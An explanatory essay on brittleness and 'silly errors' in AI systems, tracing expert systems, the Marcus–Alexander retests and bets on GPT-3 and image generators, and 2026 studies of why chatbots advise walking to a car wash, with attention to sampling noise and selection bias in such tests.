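# Brittleness in AI systems and whether scaling reduces silly mistakes

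## What brittleness, silly errors and scaling mean

In the summer of 2025, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best high-school students. A few months later, according to The Indian Express, the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk.

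AI researchers call a system brittle when it performs well on familiar inputs but fails after a change that a person would barely notice or would easily handle. For example, walking is the right answer for nearly any errand 50 metres away, unless the errand requires bringing the car. People make that adjustment without effort.

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about whether larger models fail in this way less often. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), writes that the puzzling failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told The Indian Express that every major release surprises people by how much it can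 do. Both can be right, because a system can get better on average and keep its odd failures, so it matters which of these a claim is about.

### From expert systems to chatbots

"Brittle" now mostly describes newer systems, but in the 1980s AI researchers applied it to expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called these programs brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limitations.

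His main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about the patient, matched the replies against its rules and recommended antibiotics. It scored better than practising physicians on this task and about as well as specialists. But its rules could not refer to illness or death. When a user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

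The experts McCarthy asked already disagreed about how much this mattered. Some would have let doctors buy the program if somebody kept its database current. Others thought it was far from usable because it gave no warning when a case was outside its competence. McCarthy noted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to treat it.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) describes brittleness as a fall from a high plateau of competence. When an expert system reaches the edge of its knowledge, it drops straight to incompetence. People fall too, but from a broader plateau and more gently, because they have more general knowledge underneath. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on what she knows about leaks in water pipes, then on switching the circuit off and on. A program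 for diagnosing skin disease lacks that general knowledge, and might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body has measles.

If the problem is missing general knowledge, one remedy is to supply it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) set out a plan to spend the following decade building a large store of real-world facts and common sense, including things an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat (1995) recalled that when he and Mary Shepherd started the work in 1984, they thought it had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

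John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, put his hopes in learning instead. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe his "learning classifier systems", in which the program generates its own if-then rules by trial and error. Rules that lead to reward grow stronger, and the program recombines successful ones into new candidates. Well-tested rules handle familiar situations, while newer ones apply when no other rule does. Holland (2006) explained that groups of rules can combine to handle a novel situation, so nobody has to write a rule for each situation in advance. He told Husbands, in *An Interview with John Holland*, that his methods became popular around 1990 partly because the brittleness of expert systems had become obvious.

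Today's LLMs partly combine both remedies, since they learn from far more text than anyone could turn into rules by hand. But complaints about brittleness continued, and Lenat (2019), in *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, called statistical AI brittle as well as the rule-based kind. Mitchell's essay describes a clear case from 2018, a neural network (a program made of layers of simple connected units, with connection strengths set by training) that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was highly accurate, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training pictures and not beside benign ones.

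Unlike MYCIN, which went wrong where its knowledge ran out, the lesion network went wrong on the kind of picture it was built to judge. It had learned a pattern that held in the training set but has nothing to do with skin. A plateau with an edge is a poor image for this fault, because the errors can occur anywhere, including on cases very similar to those the system handles best.

A newer term, "jagged intelligence", fits better. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted on 25 July 2024 that he had come up with it to describe the strange fact that the best LLMs solve complex mathematical problems but also "struggle with some very dumb problems". His example was a model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The longer text of his post, *Jagged Intelligence* (2024), adds senseless moves at tic-tac-toe and a model that counted two r's in "barrier",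 which has three. O'Toole (2026), tracing the wording in *Phrase*, reports that three minutes after Karpathy posted, Ethan Mollick replied that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

Jagged intelligence means performing very well on some tasks while failing at others that people find easier. The term describes performance across many tasks, whereas brittleness concerns what happens when the input to a task changes.

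### What makes an error silly

A silly error is a mistake that a person without expertise would recognise at once, such as diagnosing a car with measles. Many AI errors are not silly in this sense.

Some errors come from gaps in factual knowledge. MYCIN had no entry for the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after the program was complete, and an ordinary person would not have known about them either. Other errors are failures on hard tasks, such as the Google and OpenAI systems missing the sixth olympiad problem, and should not be called silly. Others come from ambiguous questions. A model that says 9.11 is a bigger number than 9.9 has made a silly error, but if asked which comes later, it may be right to pick 9.11, since software version 9.11 follows version 9.9. If a tester leaves out the context and accepts only one reading, an answer marked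 wrong is mostly evidence of a flaw in the test.

The boundary between silly errors and other errors is not sharp. The Indian Express describes the walk-or-drive question as essentially a trick question, though one that most people would find laughably simple. People do fall for trick questions, so a fair count of silly errors needs real people's answers to the same questions. A tester's feeling that anybody would get them right is weak evidence.

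Brittleness and silly errors can also occur separately. The lesion network was brittle, but its errors were not silly, because a layman could not have told its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A model that miscounted the letters in every word would make silly errors without being brittle, because there would be no familiar version of the task that it did well.

### How a language model produces an answer

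An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. In the main stage of training, it receives a stretch of text and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Mitchell gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strengths of its connections, to make the actual next token more probable. This process repeats many times on web pages, books, video transcripts and any other text the developers can get.

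To answer a question, the software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The picking usually involves chance, which is why engineers call it sampling. So the same model can answer the same question correctly now and wrongly a minute later, and it has an error rate even on a single question. (Some tests repeat a question for this reason, and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, or pass^k, the probability that all of them are.)

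### Easy for whom?

"Easy" in this debate means easy for people. In 2024 remarks quoted by The Indian Express, Karpathy said that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, both "by human standards". He added that in humans, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Anyone who can solve olympiad problems can also compare two decimals, so nobody tests them on it.

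Exams depend on the same correlation. A bar exam tests a few skills, and we infer many others from the result. But Mitchell points out that exams designed for humans rest on assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised large portions of the internet. If a model's skills aren't correlated the way a person's are, we can't infer from a high mark on a hard exam that it would do well on an easy one.

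There are two reasons to expect the two orderings of difficulty to differ. First, Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that nearly everyone has common knowledge such as "water flows downhill", yet it rarely passes explicitly from one person to another. People have little reason to write down what nobody needs to be told, so it may seldom appear in the text a model learns from. This argument has limits, since even Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, grants that language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. Second, models receive text in a different form. A person looking at "barrier" sees seven letters, but a model may receive the whole word as one token and has to have learned its spelling some other way.

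People still judge AI systems by human standards because they use the comparison to decide what to delegate and what to check. Someone who has just watched a system make sense of a difficult contract will probably not recheck the addition in the last line. Weeraman complained that it is hard to tell when these systems will fail at things a human can do.

### Four things that people call a bigger model

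Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data or training compute (the amount of computation used in training) while keeping the method broadly the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. The company has not revealed the sizes of its more recent models, but Mitchell thinks they are probably much larger. She reports that developers have generally found that increasing parameters and text together greatly improves a model's language.

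Post-training is the training that comes after the text-prediction stage. For example, human workers choose the best of several responses, and the developers train the model further on those preferences. The model may also work through thousands of mathematical problems in reinforcement learning, which strengthens the methods that led to right answers. Inference compute is the computation used to produce one answer. The model may write pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers, but its parameters don't change. Tools are other programs the model can use, such as a search engine or a calculator.

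Any of the four changes might fix the miscount of r's in "barrier". A larger model trained on more text might have learned the spelling of more words. Post-training might include practice in counting letters. With more inference compute, the model can write out b, a, r, r, i, e, r and count as it goes. With a tool, it can write one line of code that counts the letters. The user sees the same correct answer, "three", in each case and may credit it to the model's size.

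Only the first of these cures is scaling. This matters because a cure that depends on a tool may vanish when the tool is switched off, and training a model to count letters may not improve its tic-tac-toe. A new release often changes several of the four at once, and outsiders seldom learn how much each contributed. Comparing this year's chatbot with last year's can therefore show whether the product makes fewer silly errors, but it is a poor way to find out whether scale was the reason.

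### Three claims about progress

People who say that silly errors are going away may mean any of these:

1. Developers fix known failures. Questions that embarrassed an older model no longer trouble a newer one.
2. The error rate falls. Of all the easy questions people might put to a model, it gets a smaller share wrong.
3. A determined searcher can no longer find failures, even with time, ingenuity and many attempts.

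In an invented example, there is a pool of one million easy questions, and for simplicity each model gets any given question either always right or always wrong. The old model fails on 20,000 of them, or 2%, and critics publish 100 of these failures. The new model answers all 100 correctly and fails on only 1,000 questions in the whole pool, or 0.1%, so the error rate has fallen twentyfold.

Suppose someone goes looking for failures. If she draws questions at random, the chance that *n* draws turn up no failure is about (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. For 3,000 draws that is roughly 5%, so she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a short script can ask all 3,000 questions unattended. She can also target her search. Suppose 200 of the remaining failures are among 2,000 questions about errands that require bringing an object. Once she notices this pattern, about one question in ten from that group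 gives her a new failure to screenshot.

Fixing known failures may barely lower the error rate. If the developers had fixed only the 100 published questions, the old model's failures would have fallen from 20,000 to 19,900, or from 2% to 1.99%, but anyone who retested the published list would have reported a perfect score.

The number of AI failures in circulation doesn't show how often a model fails, because it also depends on how much the model is used. A model that answers one million questions a day with a 2% rate of silly errors will produce 20,000 of them daily. If a better model has a rate of 0.1% but answers a hundred times as many questions, it will produce 100,000.

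## Lists of failures retested on newer models, and the bets made on them

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. The essay listed simple prompts that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, had completed wrongly. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed, so Marcus wrote beginnings that had an obvious right ending. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave 24 cookies. It could complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", but it answered Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg.

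Marcus treated GPT-2 as a huge experiment to test an idea he traced to John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience and needs little built-in structure. He concluded that so far the experiment had failed. A list of failures can help test such an idea without being a benchmark. A revealing failure is evidence against a theory of how the model works, and if that failure later disappears, the critic can fairly look for another. But the list doesn't provide an error rate, because the critic chose prompts on which the model had failed.

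GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed a few months later. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, repeated the exercise in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts. They printed six failures and argued that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2. A supplement, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), records all 157 runs.

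### Alexander's retests

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave samples from both lists to an updated GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet* (2022). The newer model got five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are graded. He gave it 4.5 points on the six published GPT-3 failures.

| Prompt, shortened | Old continuation | Continuation in June 2022 |
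|---|---|---|
| Two trophies are on a table and someone adds another. The total is… | five (GPT-2) | three |
| Someone thirsty, with a bad cold, has cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. | "You are now dead." (GPT-3, 2020) | The drinker takes a sip to see whether the grape juice has spoiled the taste. |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway. To get it through, you will have to… | remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw (GPT-3, 2020) | take the legs off the table |
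| Jack already has a top, so don't buy him one. He will… | "get a top" (GPT-3, 2020) | "like a bottom" |

Alexander concluded from this that when Marcus lists some failures, a bigger model comes out a year or two later with those failures mostly gone, and Marcus then finds slightly harder ones. He therefore expected most of the silly mistakes of 2022's image generators to disappear in a system that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different".

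Alexander disputed some of the answers counted as failures. In one prompt, a speaker who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, says "I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Marcus expected "English", but Americans don't normally tell each other, in English, that they speak English fluently, so someone who mentions a language probably means another one. When Alexander reworded the prompt to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. He also got a correct answer to a prompt about keys left in a pub by rephrasing it as a plain question.

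Marcus and Davis had anticipated this defence. In 2020 they got the right answer about the grape juice by wrapping the story in a long introduction and offering two choices, dangerous or safe. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work, so although the model may have the knowledge, the user has no reliable way to get it out. Alexander has the stronger argument about Trenton, because that prompt was a poor test. But a human reader wouldn't need the introduction to see that the grape juice drinker survives, and a model that does need it is brittle in the ordinary sense.

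### Marcus's reply

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus agreed that for any given example, the chance of a correct answer had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He was less sure that it had gone up again between the first GPT-3 and the updated one. He denied that the improvement addressed the underlying problem, which he took to be the lack of a model of the world.

His article with Davis had sorted the failures into categories, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects. He wrote that OpenAI had fixed some of the examples, but he doubted that anyone would seriously claim it had solved any of the categories. As evidence, he gave a new failure. Researchers had recently found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some problem sets. The method failed on Davis's first try, when he asked when Sally's cow,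 which died yesterday, would be alive again. The model answered that a new cow must be born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest.

The cow example shows that the 2022 model could still fail badly, but the argument about kinds would be hard to disprove even if models became much more reliable. "Physical reasoning" covers an endless supply of questions, so a single new failure would show that a model hadn't solved it, and no number of fixed examples would show that it had. By that standard, a model that made one error in a million questions would have the same problem as GPT-2. Marcus did allow that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers per attempt", which is what matters to most users.

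He also raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that the published examples had ended up in the training data. OpenAI kept that data secret, so outsiders couldn't check. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3* (2022), a blog post from March, had already raised a similar suspicion. It quotes OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, a further-trained GPT-3, and infers that they were cleaning up its answers by hand. That doesn't follow, because labelling examples for post-training is a different job from patching individual answers. Alexander had also tried a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts, to see whether OpenAI had simply put in the published ones, and he reported that it hadn't. His check makes crude patching unlikely, but it can't rule out that the training data contained many similar exercises.

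The contractors matter more for Alexander's claim about size. He called the model he tested a bigger GPT-3. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, in which case it differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in its post-training, whatever its size. Its answer about the legs of the dining table may therefore be partly due to the people who taught it to give helpful answers. Even the comparison with GPT-2, a much smaller model, doesn't separate the effect of size from that of post-training, because Alexander used the same updated model for both lists.

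Changing only the wording of a prompt can also greatly change a model's answers. The LessWrong forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports putting Marcus's GPT-2 examples to GPT-3 inside a conversation with Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as very smart and always correct, and getting good answers to all of them. The result is encouraging for GPT-3, but the retest changed both the model and the prompt.

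### Why old failures improve on a retest anyway

Davis also objected to the method. Alexander retested only prompts that the older model had got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not regression.

Retesting only published failures exaggerates improvement, because a model's answers depend partly on chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly. A critic runs each prompt once and publishes the 50 or so that the model fails. A year later, somebody reruns those 50 on the same model, and it passes about 25. She reports that half of the known failures have gone, although the model has not improved. If she had also rerun the 50 prompts that the model passed the first time, she would have found about 25 new failures, and the total would still be about 50 out of 100.

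When only the failed prompts are rerun, an unchanged model can appear to have improved, and the effect is larger for a more accurate model. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of 100 prompts fails about 10, then passes about nine of those ten on the rerun. In general, if *p* is the chance of a right answer on a given prompt, the expected share of old failures that pass is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across prompts divided by the average of 1 − *p*. This share is zero only if the model always fails any prompt it has failed once.

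Chance played a part here. Marcus observed that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. He gave it a prompt about a man from Delphi, which the prompt said was in Greece, and printed three continuations. In one the man most likely spoke Greek, in another Latin, and in the third "Coptic Arabic". A critic who ran the prompt only once could have recorded either a success or a failure.

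The supplement to the 2020 article accidentally demonstrates the same effect. Before the recorded runs, Marcus and Davis tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game powered by some version of GPT-3, and threw out every prompt that got a reasonable answer, so all the remaining prompts had already failed once. When Summers-Stay ran them on GPT-3 directly, they succeeded in 71 of 157 runs (45%), without any newer model. The game may have used a different version or different settings, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Marcus and Davis called the counts "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress.

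They ran most prompts at two settings, one that always takes the model's most probable output and another that allows some randomness. For two of the six published failures, the other setting had produced an acceptable answer. One was the dining table prompt, where the model took the table apart at the second setting. The other was a story in which someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The published version moves on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at the other setting the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass. Alexander counted both prompts among his four clear successes, though the 2020 version of GPT-3 had already managed each of them in one run out of two.

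Luck could easily explain the score on the six GPT-3 prompts. If GPT-3 had a 45% chance of answering each one correctly, a rerun would give four or more right answers about one time in four. Luck is a much worse explanation for the GPT-2 prompts. Marcus put GPT-2's accuracy on a small benchmark of his own at about 20.6%, and at that rate it would get five or more of nine right only about 2% of the time. These estimates are rough because they assume the same chance on every prompt, but they suggest that the improvement over GPT-2 was real and leave the smaller improvement over GPT-3 in doubt.

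The obvious remedy is to rerun every example, including those the older model got right. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) did this within days of Alexander's post, running each of 80 examples once.

| Year | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They agreed that the newer version was less likely to give "risibly bizarre" answers or wander off the subject, and that its errors tended to be subtler. But on a strict scale the gain was slight, and the newer version failed some tests that the older one had passed. In one story, directions to a bridge include a warning that anyone who reaches the town of Gloucester has gone too far. The walker daydreams and ends up in Gloucester. In 2020 the model recognised at both settings that the walker had overshot, which Marcus and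 Davis called one of GPT-3's more impressive successes, but in 2022 the newer version advised continuing north.

Marcus concluded that Alexander's better result may have been a fluke. He may be right, but the full rerun is also weak evidence. With so few runs, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 18, so the data are consistent with either no improvement or a large one. A single run per prompt also can't establish that the model got worse, since the failure on the walker prompt may have been chance.

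Results were noisy even on the six prompts that both sides tested. Alexander awarded 4.5 points out of six, while Davis and Marcus counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures. The gap arose partly because the model gave Davis and Marcus a worse continuation about the grape juice, and partly because the two sides graded similar answers differently. In one prompt, a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court. Both sides got very similar continuations, with a caveat that this would normally be inappropriate followed by excuses for it. Alexander gave half a point, but Davis and Marcus gave none because theirs also included a claim that a court might allow it in hot weather.

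Selection can also favor the critics. Davis posted another collection, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), and described it as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically". He disclosed that, for one story, he had left out about ten runs in which GPT-3 gave the right answer. But a reader who sees only the collection can't work out how often the model fails.

### The bet on GPT-4 that Alexander declined

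Marcus proposed a test with new prompts. He would bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and if the model had basically the same architecture with more data. He added that they might need three paragraphs instead of one to break the model, but that they would still be able to do it.

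Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he also expected them to find many problems. He had argued that particular flaws would mostly get fixed. By mid-June, the two men agreed on more than their headlines suggested. Both accepted that known failures often disappear and that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer an easy question correctly, and neither expected GPT-4 to withstand a determined search for failures. They disagreed about whether models would keep improving until silly errors became rare.

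Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 there would be a deep-learning language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He said this might mean, for example, a model that beats a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. This prediction is about the error rate, and a ten-year-old's performance is a sensible standard for judging it.

He had already tried something similar on a small scale, giving the questions to someone he called "the local five-year-old", who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child proves very little, but hardly anyone else in the exchange had tested a human. A human comparison would have helped, because some items on the 2020 list are not easy. Four are about what an astronaut on the Moon sees when she looks towards the Earth during an eclipse. GPT-3 failed all eight runs of these items in 2020 and all four in 2022. Many adults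 would have to draw a diagram to answer them, so these failures shouldn't count as silly errors.

### The image bet

The bet that did go ahead was about pictures. Alexander had been asking DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for stained-glass windows, and it kept mixing up the parts. A request for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder could produce a creature that was half woman and half raven. The missing skill is usually called compositionality, roughly the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failure showed something fundamental that such systems lack, and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

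They agreed on five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

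On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image generator available and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The stake was almost certainly $100, which is the figure in the terms Alexander printed in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) and the amount he asked Vitor to pay. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later graded some of the pictures, put it at $3,000.

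The bet's rule was lenient because it measured pass@10. Suppose a generator gets every detail right in only one image out of five. It has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one correct image in ten, and about a 99% chance of doing so on three or more of the five prompts, which would have won Alexander the bet.

In September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, Scott Alexander announced that he had won. *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none of the five prompts right, Google's Parti got two, and Google's Imagen got three (the cat, the llama and the basketball). Imagen did not generate images of people, so the prompts used robots instead.

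Commenters objected, and Surge asked ten of its raters to judge each of Imagen's pictures. Nine of the ten accepted the best image of the cat. They split five to five on the llama because the object near its tail looked to some of them like a globe. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or recognized the cathedral as one, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

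Surge had also shown people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, and one rater mistook the raven's key for an umbrella. People find something in a picture more easily when they know it is supposed to be there. Alexander also had a bet on the result, which made him especially poorly placed to judge. Anyone who grades a model's answers while hoping for a particular result has the same problem, including critics.

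Progress was slower than Alexander had claimed in 2022. In January 2024, Surge's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. That December, Alexander gave Imagen 3 three out of five but left the bet open because he had no independent grader. On 1 June 2025, a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, OpenAI's model behind ChatGPT at the time, and all five pictures were right on the first try, a far stricter standard than the bet required. The essayist Gwern, whom the two bettors had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

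Marcus agreed as well, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), but objected to the opening of Alexander's announcement, which said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that success on five prompts doesn't establish mastery, especially when the prompts have been public for three years and a company could have trained its model on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had only two heads and the bicycle still had a wheel. Marcus wrote that in under an hour he had half a dozen clear counterexamples that a teenager could recognise.

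Marcus is right about mastery, since GPT-4o couldn't quite get one of Alexander's own prompts right, a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven holding a key. Contamination is a weaker explanation for the success, though. Marcus pointed out that the model did well on the prompts people had discussed and worse on new ones, but his new prompt was also much harder, with five figures, most of them unlike what such things normally look like. Telling memorising from skill would take new prompts about as hard as the old ones. Marcus's article has one, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and he reports that GPT-4o drew it correctly.

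Marcus ended by offering another bet and predicting that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This repeats the GPT-4 proposal, but for images and with a date. Both proposals concern whether someone looking for failures can find them, so Marcus could be right even if image generators get nearly every ordinary request right.

### Which claim the lists support

Retests like these support the claim that known failures get fixed. Image models went from failing all five prompts to passing all five in three years, and most of the GPT-2 prompts went from wrong to right in two and a half. Chance variation between runs probably can't explain either improvement.

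Retests of old lists can't show how far the error rate fell, because nobody drew the prompts from the questions that people ordinarily ask. Marcus and Davis chose theirs to be difficult for the technology of the day and discarded the ones that AI Dungeon handled. A model could improve greatly on everyday questions and gain little on such a list, or the reverse. Retests also can't show that a determined searcher would find no failures, because they involve no search. Whenever Marcus or Davis did search, they found a failure within minutes or hours.

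A better retest would run the old and new models side by side on the whole list, several times per prompt, with graders who don't know which model wrote which answer. It would also include new prompts of the same difficulty, written before anyone had seen either model's answers, and give the test to ordinary people. The rerun by Davis and Marcus included the first list's successes as well as its failures, which made it a fairer test than Alexander's. But they didn't have the old model to run again, so they could use only its answers from 2020.

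## Recent failures that people spot at once, and their causes

In February 2026 a question about washing a car spread across social media. It began, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and ended, "Should I walk or drive?" The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is to drive, but most chatbots recommended walking. Weeraman's question about the repair shop works the same way. Many people have tested the car wash question, so there are repeated runs, a large human control group and experiments on the cause, which the old lists of GPT-2 and GPT-3 failures mostly lacked.

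### The car wash question

The best-known test comes from Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports that Opper put the question to 53 models with no other instructions and made each one choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 models chose "drive". Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five models were right all ten times: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right on some runs, and 33 were wrong every time.

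The models were right about as often on the second test as on the first. Wunderlich's scores add up to 106 right answers in 530 runs, or 20%, compared with 21% on the single run. He writes that the results got worse, but only the pass mark had changed, from one right answer to ten in a row. Passing doesn't prove that a model is reliable, since one that is right 75% of the time will pass about once in 18 attempts. Grok-4 chose walking in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models.

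The wrong answers were very similar, citing the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Two of the 11 right answers on the first run, from Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, were right by accident. Their reasoning was that walking burns calories, that producing the food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore greener. On the next ten runs, Sonar's answers contained the same reasoning each time but concluded that the user should walk.

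Opper has a commercial interest in showing that models are unreliable, because its article recommends its own tools for correcting them. But Christopher Horrocks, who declares in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that he has no financial interest in any AI company, found the same failure. He typed a similar question, with the car wash 100 feet away, into the chat windows that ordinary subscribers use. On his methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, he explains that he opened a fresh chat each time, counted only the first response and then deleted the conversation. By 3 May 2026, 34 of his 89 recorded runs (38%) had failed. That is much lower than the 80% in Opper's runs, but he tested newer systems, often with extended reasoning switched on.

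Models released in 2026 still gave different answers. In Opper's later poll, 22 models recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended driving, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended walking. In another Opper poll, 36 of 49 answers were for walking, and in a third, 15 of 29 were for driving. Opper polled a different set of models each time, so the totals don't show a trend.

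### Why models recommend walking

The wrong answers suggest that the models give more weight to the short distance than to the purpose of the trip. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Model Says Walk*. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that they could compare the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word for each prompt without having the model write an answer. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings they tried. The average odds ranged from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1.

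They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, distance would make no difference to the car wash answer. In fact, all seven models leaned less towards walking as the distance grew, in much the same way as they did for coffee. If *s*(*d*) is the logarithm of the odds in favour of walking a distance *d*, the pattern is roughly

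*s*(*d*) for the car wash ≈ *s*(*d*) for coffee − *c*,

where *c* is about the same at every distance for a given model.

For example, Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, favoured walking to the car wash when it was one kilometre away and driving when it was two. When the trip was for coffee, it didn't favour driving until the distance reached five kilometres. So needing the car at the car wash affected the answer, but only as one consideration weighed against distance.

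The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving in every wording of the car wash question. But it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so it took little to shift it towards driving. In Opper's test, where it had to give a reason, it was right in only one run out of ten. Li and colleagues measured the odds of each answer before the model wrote out any reasoning, which can change the answer in either direction.

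The models usually have the knowledge they need. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, putting the car wash 100 metres away, and the model recommended walking every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 conversations. Jo acknowledges that this was a heavy hint, but it gave the model no new facts. In Opper's later poll, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended walking and then added that an automatic car wash would obviously require driving the car through it.

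Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found the same gap between identifying a problem and acting on it. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that invite a calculation. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, identified the flaw but still went along with the request in 44% of cases.

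Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had made a strong model fail, so these figures are not everyday error rates. The grading was also strict, since a model that pointed out the flaw but still supplied a plan didn't pass.

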